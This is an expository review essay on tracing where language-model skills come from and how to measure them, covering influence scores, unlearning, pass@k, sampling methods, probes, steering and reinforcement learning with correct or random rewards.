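Scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues averaged them over groups in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), first released as *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* They used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and its training corpus, Dolma 3, which contains about 1.26 billion different documents. Automatic classifiers sorted the web pages and scanned documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each group.

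They scored the groups on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge covers science. The other two are parts of MMLU, one covering social science and the other covering science and maths. They chose these tests to separate social from scientific subjects, and reasoning from knowledge.

The scoring method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of a document with the gradient of a test question:

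score(x, q) = sum over k of g̃ₖ(x) · g̃ₖ(q)

Each *k* is one of the model's weight matrices. For each matrix, TrackStar compresses the gradient to 256 numbers, adjusts it for curvature and scales it to a standard length. The product is high when the document and the question would change the parameters in similar directions, and negative when the directions are opposite. Scaling removes the gradient's original size, so a score doesn't show how many points a document added to the test result.

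Matlin and colleagues then averaged the scores in each group and reported each average as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of all 576 groups. On SocialIQA, "Literature, Customer Support" scored +16, far above every other group. It consists largely of short questions and answers from book clubs. It scored −7.3 on MMLU social sciences, −5.8 on MMLU science and maths, and −1.9 on ARC-Challenge. The highest-scoring groups on those three tests were mostly documentation.

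That group contains only about 34,000 documents, or 0.003 per cent of the corpus. The method gives every group the same weight whatever its size, so it shows which kind of text helps most per document, not which kind contributed most to the skill. The classifiers also didn't sort the separate collections of code, maths, academic papers and Wikipedia, so the scores can't show how much these contributed to science reasoning.

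One outlier can also distort a comparison of whole profiles. Across all 576 groups, SocialIQA's scores correlated only weakly with those of the other tests (0.06 to 0.22), while the other tests correlated with each other at 0.53 to 0.86. The published figures imply that leaving out the book-club group would raise SocialIQA's correlations to about 0.35 to 0.37, which is still lower than those among the other tests.

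The pattern may also be specific to SocialIQA. The paper scored the same groups on other social tests, including NegotiationToM, which covers the beliefs and desires of people in a negotiation. The two highest-ranked groups for that test were documentation, so "social reasoning" is too broad a name for what the book-club text supports.

### Making the model forget

Matlin and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring documents mattered by using unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to leave everything else intact. For each of the 24 topics, they had OLMo 3's base model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores for a given test and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. They did this three times per topic, giving 72 comparisons for each test.

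| Test | Extra loss of accuracy from forgetting high-scoring documents (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU science and maths | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

On SocialIQA, where the model originally scored 80.3 per cent, the documents selected by score mattered more than random documents on the same topic. There was little or no such difference on MMLU, and on ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more. The experiment also selected documents by topic, so it didn't test the book-club group on its own.

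The first version of the paper describes the random sets as the same size as the selected sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later page on the project, gives 1,000 random documents and 200 selected ones. If the later figures are right, the SocialIQA result is more striking, because the selected documents did more damage than five times as many random ones. HCAI-Lab also lists repeats of the test on two other open models, Comma and DCLM.

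Unlearning documents differs from never training on them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared small chess models that had unlearned how to respond to check with models that had never been taught it. When training resumed, still without those moves, the models that had unlearned the skill by one common method recovered most of it within 12 steps, while the others barely changed. The skill had survived in a form the test didn't detect. Matlin's experiment shows that forgetting certain documents harms SocialIQA performance, but a model that had never seen them might have learned the same skill from other text.

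### What remains of a single document

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured it directly in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 2.5 billion tokens. In 24 copies, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences at step 200 of 9,536 with a sequence containing a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. The other eight copies had no replacement. Copies with the same random seed were identical until that step.

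Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage gave each of its tokens about 4 per cent more probability than the models that had seen the other passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect the original effect, if it had lasted, for the invented person but not for the real one. For the real person, the original effect was 0.044 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), but the experiment could only reliably detect a final effect of 0.079 nats or more.

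Replacing one sequence did have a lasting effect on the parameters. The distance between the final models and their counterparts trained on the original sequence was 44 per cent of the distance between two models with different random seeds. But random characters moved the parameters about as far as prose did, because changing any sequence slightly alters the rest of training. The distance therefore does not show what the new sequence contained.

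This makes the effect of a single document hard to measure even with full retraining. In the final models, the largest difference from a twin trained without any replacement was 0.052 nats, on a passage the model had never seen. A researcher who retrained a model without one document and compared it with the original could easily mistake such drift for the document's influence. Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing models that had all received some replacement.

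That experiment used one small model and one pair of passages, each seen once and early in training, so text seen repeatedly or later might leave a stronger trace. Later training also affects whether a model can use what it has learned. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned one fact and then ten others. The models could still use the first fact less than 10 per cent of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and over 40 per cent of the time when they came as varied examples. Some models still gave the original statement a higher probability after they had stopped answering questions about it. A document can therefore affect the log-probability that an influence function uses without helping the model to answer.

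### From influence to origin

Even a perfect influence score would not always show where a skill came from. Suppose 10,000 pages explain long multiplication and any 500 of them would be enough to teach it. Removing one page changes nothing, so each page's influence is about zero, even though the model learned to multiply from these pages. The sum of all 10,000 scores is also about zero. Facts are easier to trace because fewer documents usually contain them. Single documents have little influence on a model's answers to maths problems, as one would expect if many documents teach the same method, but this can't show how many of them the model needed.

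A document can also have a high influence without teaching the skill. For example, a customer-support page might teach a model that questions are usually followed by answers. If the model could already reason about social situations, that page would raise its SocialIQA score by making it answer more often or more clearly. A page that taught only the question-and-answer format should have little influence when the same questions are put in other formats.

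The evidence that particular documents taught an ability is strongest when they contain the relevant method, they influence the model's answers to many different problems of that kind, and a model trained without them performs worse. The slope documents in Ruis and colleagues' study meet the first two conditions, but nobody has trained the Command R models without them. PaLM's translation pairs meet the first and third, though only smaller models have shown the drop in performance. When thousands of documents teach a skill, removing them one at a time would have almost no effect, so some researchers remove whole kinds of text before training.

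## What do prompts, repeated attempts and internal measurements show?

Retraining a model without some of its training documents is expensive, and outsiders can't do it at all for a closed model. It is cheaper to examine a finished base model, which researchers can do without further training by changing the prompt, drawing many answers instead of one, or studying the numbers inside the model. These methods can reveal skills that an ordinary test misses, but they can also make a model look more skilled than it is.

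### Getting a base model to answer

A base model continues text, so testers write the start of a document in which the right answer would come next. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) gives a typical set-up for MMLU. The prompt has a line announcing multiple-choice questions with answers, then five solved questions, then the test question, and ends with "Answer:". Software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters at that point and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

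Solved examples in a prompt show the model that an answer follows each question and how long it should be. They may also show it how to solve the problem, which makes a better score harder to interpret. A tester who puts worked multiplications before 47 × 36 could repeat the test with worked additions in the same layout. If the additions improve the score just as much, the multiplications helped mostly by showing the format.

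Adding a model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, can lower its accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that this happened to all six models tested on 200 maths questions. One of them was Qwen3-8B, which its developer had trained to chat, so the problem isn't limited to base models.

No single prompt is best for every model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuned models and found that they shared the same best prompt template on only about 30 per cent of datasets. Using one prompt for every model may therefore put some at a disadvantage. Picking the best of many prompts by their test scores will overstate the result, so it is safer to choose the prompt using separate questions. Wording mattered less when the tester supplied the possible answers and compared their probabilities,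 but choosing from a list is also easier than producing an answer.

Sometimes a model does badly on a task only because it is biased towards one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time and scored 50 per cent, because half the conclusions were valid. But it preferred "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Researchers used problems with a different logical structure to set a higher threshold for how strong the preference had to be to count as a "yes", and accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

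Making a model begin its answer with a particular word can also improve its results. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model solved 10.0 per cent on its first attempt, and 13.2 per cent when forced to begin with "Alright". They chose this word because a version of the model trained with RL always began that way. That version solved 19.3 per cent, so a word with no mathematical content closed about a third of the gap between the two models.

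How software picks tokens can matter even more. Karan and Du (2025) found in *Reasoning with Sampling* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with ordinary sampling and 69.0 per cent at a lower temperature, so testing it only with ordinary sampling would badly underestimate it.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. A tester could draw *k* answers and look, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

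pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 correctly in 2 of 64 attempts, and the tester wants pass@8. The fraction is the share of eight-answer selections that contain only wrong answers. Most of its factors cancel, which leaves

pass@8 = 1 − (56 × 55) / (64 × 63) ≈ 0.24

If a model's true success rate is *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Substituting the observed rate of 2/64 for *p* gives 0.22, slightly less than the estimate above. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, so researchers prefer the longer formula.

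A test score is an average over problems, which can hide large differences between models. Suppose model F has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while model G always solves 60 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, F averages 2 per cent and G 60 per cent. With 256 attempts, F averages 99.4 per cent and G still averages 60 per cent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that when *k*, the number of attempts, is large, the measure mainly shows whether the chance of success is above zero. It proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given reliability. At a reliability of 50 per cent, F would score 0 and G 60 per cent.

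### When base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with their RL-trained versions. The maths experiments covered Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six tests ranged from the school problems in GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 128 attempts per problem on the easier tests and up to 1,024 on the hardest.

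The researchers left solved examples out of the prompts because examples might affect how the base models reasoned. Without examples, the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but given enough attempts, they also produced correct answers in the right format.

The RL-trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

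In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it at several stages. They kept 821 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH dataset for testing.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
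| After 450 steps of RL | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the base model solved only about seven more Omni-MATH problems than the trained model at 256 attempts, and it was slightly behind on MATH500. Its lead on Omni-MATH became clear only with longer training. There is therefore stronger evidence that base models catch up with trained models than that they overtake them. Because scores for few and many attempts can move in opposite directions, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results at several values of *k*.

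Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures. A program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck, so the programming results are harder to dismiss. But those comparisons started from models that had already been post-trained, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With enough attempts, guessing works. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of guessing an answer, its chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts is

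1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64 per cent of problems, or about 19 of the 30 in AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of them, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Neither model guesses at random, since both usually write out a solution, but the counts alone are poor evidence of skill.

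Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and it reached the correct answer with valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when answering without any working, which left 18. The base model rarely solved seven of these. They found valid reasoning for five and none for one, and the seventh was unclear because the solution skipped steps.

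Even a careful reader can miss mistakes in a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is about 900 residents who own various things, and the model finds the right method after several false starts. But it adds the owners of each thing to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the overlaps to 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel out when it subtracts one total from the other, so it gets the correct answer, 73. This may be a coincidence, but the competition took place in early 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so the answer might also have been in the model's training data.

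Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so some researchers have used another model to check them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model also approves the reasoning. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. If the judge was reliable, the base model often used faulty reasoning when it reached a correct answer only after many attempts.

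The judge may not have been reliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an audit that inserted errors into correct solutions. The judges accepted solutions with corrupted steps almost as often as the originals. Two of them mostly rejected wrong final answers, but did so less often when the same wrong answer also appeared throughout the working. They were largely checking whether a solution agreed with its own answer. For now, the samples that people have read are better evidence than those judged by models, even though they are smaller.

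### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose that a model fails a problem 64 times in a row. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* for which 64 failures would happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^64 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.046

A model that solves a problem 4.6 per cent of the time would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. To rule out success rates above one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to the prompt and temperature tested.

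A model's results on one set of problems can also be a misleading guide to its ability on similar ones. In the training experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), one model solved none of 150 test problems with 64 attempts at each, but it solved 6 of 2,000 similar training problems, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

### Finding good answers without a checker

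A model with a high pass@256 may still be of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. Karan and Du tried to pick better answers using only the base model's own probabilities. They sample whole answers from what they call the power distribution, which gives each answer *x* a probability proportional to p(x)^α. Here p(x) is the model's original probability for *x* and α is a number above 1, so likely answers become even more likely.

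Lowering the temperature serves a similar purpose but works on one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40 per cent and leads to a single solution. The second has a probability of 60 per cent and leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20 per cent. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities of the openings, giving 0.16 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the model picks the second opening 69 per cent of the time. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probabilities of whole solutions, giving 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second. The model then picks the first opening 57 per cent of the time, because that opening leads to the most probable solution.

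Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model writes a new version from there on.
3. The software keeps the new version x′ in place of the old one x with probability A.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block.

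The formula for A is

A = min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of producing the new version from the old one. A more probable version usually replaces a less probable one, but the software sometimes accepts a step in the other direction, which helps it avoid getting stuck. On MATH500 the procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

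These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. The RL version was trained on maths problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL-trained version | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

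Power sampling came close to the RL-trained version in maths and science and beat it slightly in programming, without using a checker to identify correct answers. But most of the improvement on MATH500 came from lowering the temperature, and the full procedure added about six points more. Memorised text is also highly probable, so on old tests like these, power sampling might sometimes produce a memorised solution. Karan and Du's results don't distinguish this from better reasoning.

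The method also seems to work less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran it on three other base models and gained 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 400 of the 500 problems in at least one of eight runs, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling, so it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME, where answers are longer, it gave no consistent gain for either Qwen model, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. The rewriting procedure may be partly responsible. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another way to approximate the same distribution that is similarly accurate and 7 to 40 times faster, but it wasn't tested on AIME.

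### Testing the steps separately

A model that never solves a problem may lack one of the necessary skills, or it may have them all but fail to combine them. Qu proposes a set of measurements to distinguish these cases. One, called effective support, is whether the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates this with pass@k and a check of the reasoning. The other measurements require a correct reference solution, divided into steps, from a person, a stronger model or a program.

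Qu calls each step a primitive skill and tests it on its own. The tester gives the model any earlier results it needs and tells it which operation to carry out. For 47 × 36, the steps are 47 × 30, 47 × 6 and 1,410 + 282. Suppose the model gets them right 95, 98 and 60 per cent of the time. Qu's summary measure is the lowest of these, 60 per cent, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

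If mistakes in different steps were independent, this model would get all three steps right about 56 per cent of the time. If it solves only 2 per cent of such problems, arithmetic errors don't explain the gap. It may not break the problem into steps, or it may lose track halfway.

The handoff curve helps to locate the trouble. The tester supplies the first *t* steps of the reference solution and measures H(t), the chance that the model finishes correctly. With no steps supplied, H(0) is the ordinary success rate, here 2 per cent. Qu defines the composition gap as

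G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

If the model succeeds 58 per cent of the time after the line "47 × 30 = 1,410", then G(1) is 56 points. Having one fewer step to do accounts for only about 3 of those points, so the model probably didn't know how to begin or didn't realise it should write out its working.

Supplying the first few lines of a reference solution also shows the model the format, as solved examples do. Qu suggests comparing different kinds of help, such as giving only the intermediate result or naming the next operation. If the solution comes from a public website, its first lines may also prompt the model to reproduce the rest from memory, so a newly written solution would be better.

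The measurements sometimes contradict each other, as when a model solves a whole problem but fails the individual steps. In that case, Qu recommends reading the model's successful attempts. If they follow a different method, the tester chose the wrong steps. If they follow the expected method, the questions about single steps were probably badly designed. If the reasoning is invalid, the model may have used a shortcut or remembered the answer, and the tester should expect it to do badly on new problems.

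A failure on a single step can be as ambiguous as a failure on the whole problem. Some of the small models in Qu's experiment almost never carried out one operation when asked for it alone, yet used it correctly inside complete solutions. Qu also hasn't shown that the step tests improve predictions of later training when pass@k is already known. The experiment used simple operations on strings of digits, but real problems can usually be divided into steps in many ways.

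### Reading information from activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the probe can distinguish nouns from verbs in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the difference.

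But a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Given activations that identify 47 and 36, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for tasks where every word gets a label. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always count as a preposition. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

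selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified the real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random ones with 71.2 per cent. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have identified the real parts of speech largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real parts of speech.

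Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always gets the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was learning very little by itself. Activations contain the identity of each word, which may help a probe memorise the labels. So low selectivity is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

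Even a highly selective probe shows only that information can be read from a model's activations. Suppose a linear probe finds the last digit of 47 × 36, a 2, in the activations, but the model writes 1,690. The model didn't use the digit, even though it was available. A probe can also pick up information that the model computes for some other purpose, or that anyone could get from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted, before a model stated its answer, whether the answer would be right. Its AUC was 0.758, but a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better.

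Probes can still detect information that sampling misses. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes factual questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe that scored answers using the model's activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Pass@1,000 would be zero, so a tester relying on repeated attempts would conclude that the model didn't know the fact. However, the probe was trained on labelled answers, and recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it. The result is therefore good evidence that the model stored something about the fact, but much weaker evidence that the model could use that information.

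### Changing activations

Researchers can alter a model's activations to find out whether the information in them affects what the model does. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. If the model then starts checking its work, for example, the vector has caused the change.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reasoning models made from them. They grouped each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's choice of token.

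They then let the base model solve maths problems with both models running. Where the two preferred the same next token, the base model wrote it as usual. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of step should come next, and the software added the matching vector to the base model. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this made up:

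recovery = (steered model − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 per cent, its RL-trained version 95.8 per cent and the steered base model 81.8 per cent. Steering therefore recovered about 60 per cent of the gain from RL training. Across four models trained with RL and three maths tests, it recovered about 76 per cent of the gain on average while intervening at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

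Control experiments on two of the models suggest that the particular vectors mattered. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Random vectors of the same size made both models perform worse than they did without steering. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the vectors changed the models' answers and random ones didn't help.

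Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors on the reasoning model's tokens and used that model to choose when to apply them. Their experiment therefore shows that the base model could carry out many of the steps when another model chose the timing. Zhang and colleagues gave a base model more direct help on AIME by replacing about 4 per cent of its tokens with those of its RL-trained version, which closed 90 per cent of the gap between the two. A replacement token can contain part of the solution, so this result is weaker evidence of the base model's own ability than one obtained with a few steering vectors.

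Some of the recovered accuracy may also have come from better formatting. On GSM8K, the unsteered Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 per cent, slightly less than the 71.5 per cent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so something other than mathematical skill probably lowered its score. Steering raised that score to 95.5 per cent. Testing the unsteered model with solved examples in the prompt would show how much of the gain it could have made without steering.

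Steering recovered only about 11 per cent of the gap for four other reasoning models, which had learned by imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues think imitation taught these models new ways of reasoning that the base models lacked. They acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find the right vectors. The base models might also have been able to reason in these ways if given some other prompt or intervention.

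## When further training brings out a skill, was it there before?

Further training, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters. If a base model gets 47 × 36 right only after post-training, that training may have brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. A researcher with the pre-training corpus could at least look for lessons in multiplication, but most of the models in this dispute come from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and outsiders don't have the corpus for either.

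### The dispute about post-training

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated LIMA's responses as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43 per cent of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that the training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

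The best argument for this view is the difference in quantity. LIMA's examples came to about 750,000 tokens, while pre-training had used 1.4 trillion. Reinforcement learning supplies even less information per answer, since a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, calls pre-training "the foundation of capability" and says that learning new facts afterwards from small collections of text is very inefficient. If so, a large improvement from 1,000 examples probably draws on what the model learned in pre-training. But Yang also proposes a remedy, expanding the small collection into a large and varied synthetic one, so his work is compatible with late training adding knowledge.

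People who think post-training can create abilities point out that it changes the same parameters as pre-training. Reinforcement learning can build skill from nothing. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became stronger than any earlier Go program without seeing a human game. Worked solutions from a stronger model can also contain methods that the base model lacked. A model that could do every step of a calculation, but never all of them in a row, has gained something useful once it can complete the whole calculation.

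LIMA doesn't refute any of this, because its judges compared responses to open-ended requests, where tone and layout matter a lot. Those comparisons provide little evidence about whether post-training can teach a model to solve hard problems.

### Can anyone measure the difference?

In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed distinguishing elicited capabilities from created ones by the base model's "accessible support", the behaviour it can practically produce. Post-training elicits a capability if it only makes such behaviour more likely, and creates one if it enables the model to practically produce new behaviour. The training method doesn't determine which of these happens, because supervised fine-tuning can pass on a stronger model's methods and reinforcement learning may only make a rare answer common.

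The line between bringing out a skill and creating one is hard to find in practice, and the formula for ideal training with a reward shows why. Take a correct answer with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1. If β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, is 0.2, the trained model gives the answer 0.015 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1 this rises to 2.2 per cent, and with β at 0.05 to 99.8 per cent. Whether the answer looks out of reach or easy to elicit therefore depends on β. Real training also can't reward the answer until the model produces it, and 10,000 attempts would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing it.

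GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, makes the problem of finding the answer concrete. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 fail, there is no difference between them to learn from.

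Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded four Qwen models for writing one exact film quotation, with no partial credit, and sampled each model 10,000 times before and after training.

| Model | Wrote the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
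| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Training worked better when the reward gave partial credit. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 per cent when the reward measured how close its text was to the quotation. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it had solved in about 4 per cent of attempts before training. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10 per cent, while a reward for each of five intermediate results raised it to 92 per cent.

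Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. Their results don't quite show this. A model that solves a problem in 5 of 128 attempts can already reach the solution, so Li and Liu would call the improvement elicitation. When the researchers first trained the model never to give the right answer, RL with partial credit increased the intermediate marks it earned, but it still never gave the right answer. The marking scheme also contained the main steps of the solution, which a right-or-wrong reward doesn't supply.

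It is easier to show that training brought out an existing skill than that it created a new one. If a base model produces complete, valid solutions more often than guessing would explain, later training didn't have to create that ability. To establish that training created the skill, a tester would have to show that the base model couldn't produce such solutions with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts. Base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions after hundreds of attempts, which suggests that training brought out existing skills, but this doesn't resolve the question for problems that neither model solves.

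### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

Another approach is to remove the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
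| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer condition, the researchers chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded it for giving that answer. They suspect that this still helped because many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, and because the model had to present its answer properly to earn the reward. Neither reason applies to the coin toss, which rewarded answers at random. It worked about as well when each attempt had a 30 or 70 per cent chance of a reward, and even a 0.1 per cent chance produced a similar gain.

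The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. The training procedure was the same, so the difference presumably comes from what the models had already learned.

It may seem that random rewards work because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right. But then most of the unrewarded answers are right too, and GRPO pushes those down. On average the pushes cancel out. Shao and colleagues blame a safety device called clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20 per cent either way:

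- A token that starts at 50 per cent has limits of 40 and 60 per cent. If it drifts below 40, only upward pushes count, and if it drifts above 60, only downward ones do.
- A token that starts at 85 per cent has limits of 68 and 102 per cent. It can never exceed 102 per cent, so clipping can push it up but never down.

Random rewards would then make a model's most likely choices even more likely. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found no reliable improvement without clipping, although scores in some of those runs rose or fell by chance. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the model's strength explains the gains, which also occur outside the Qwen family.

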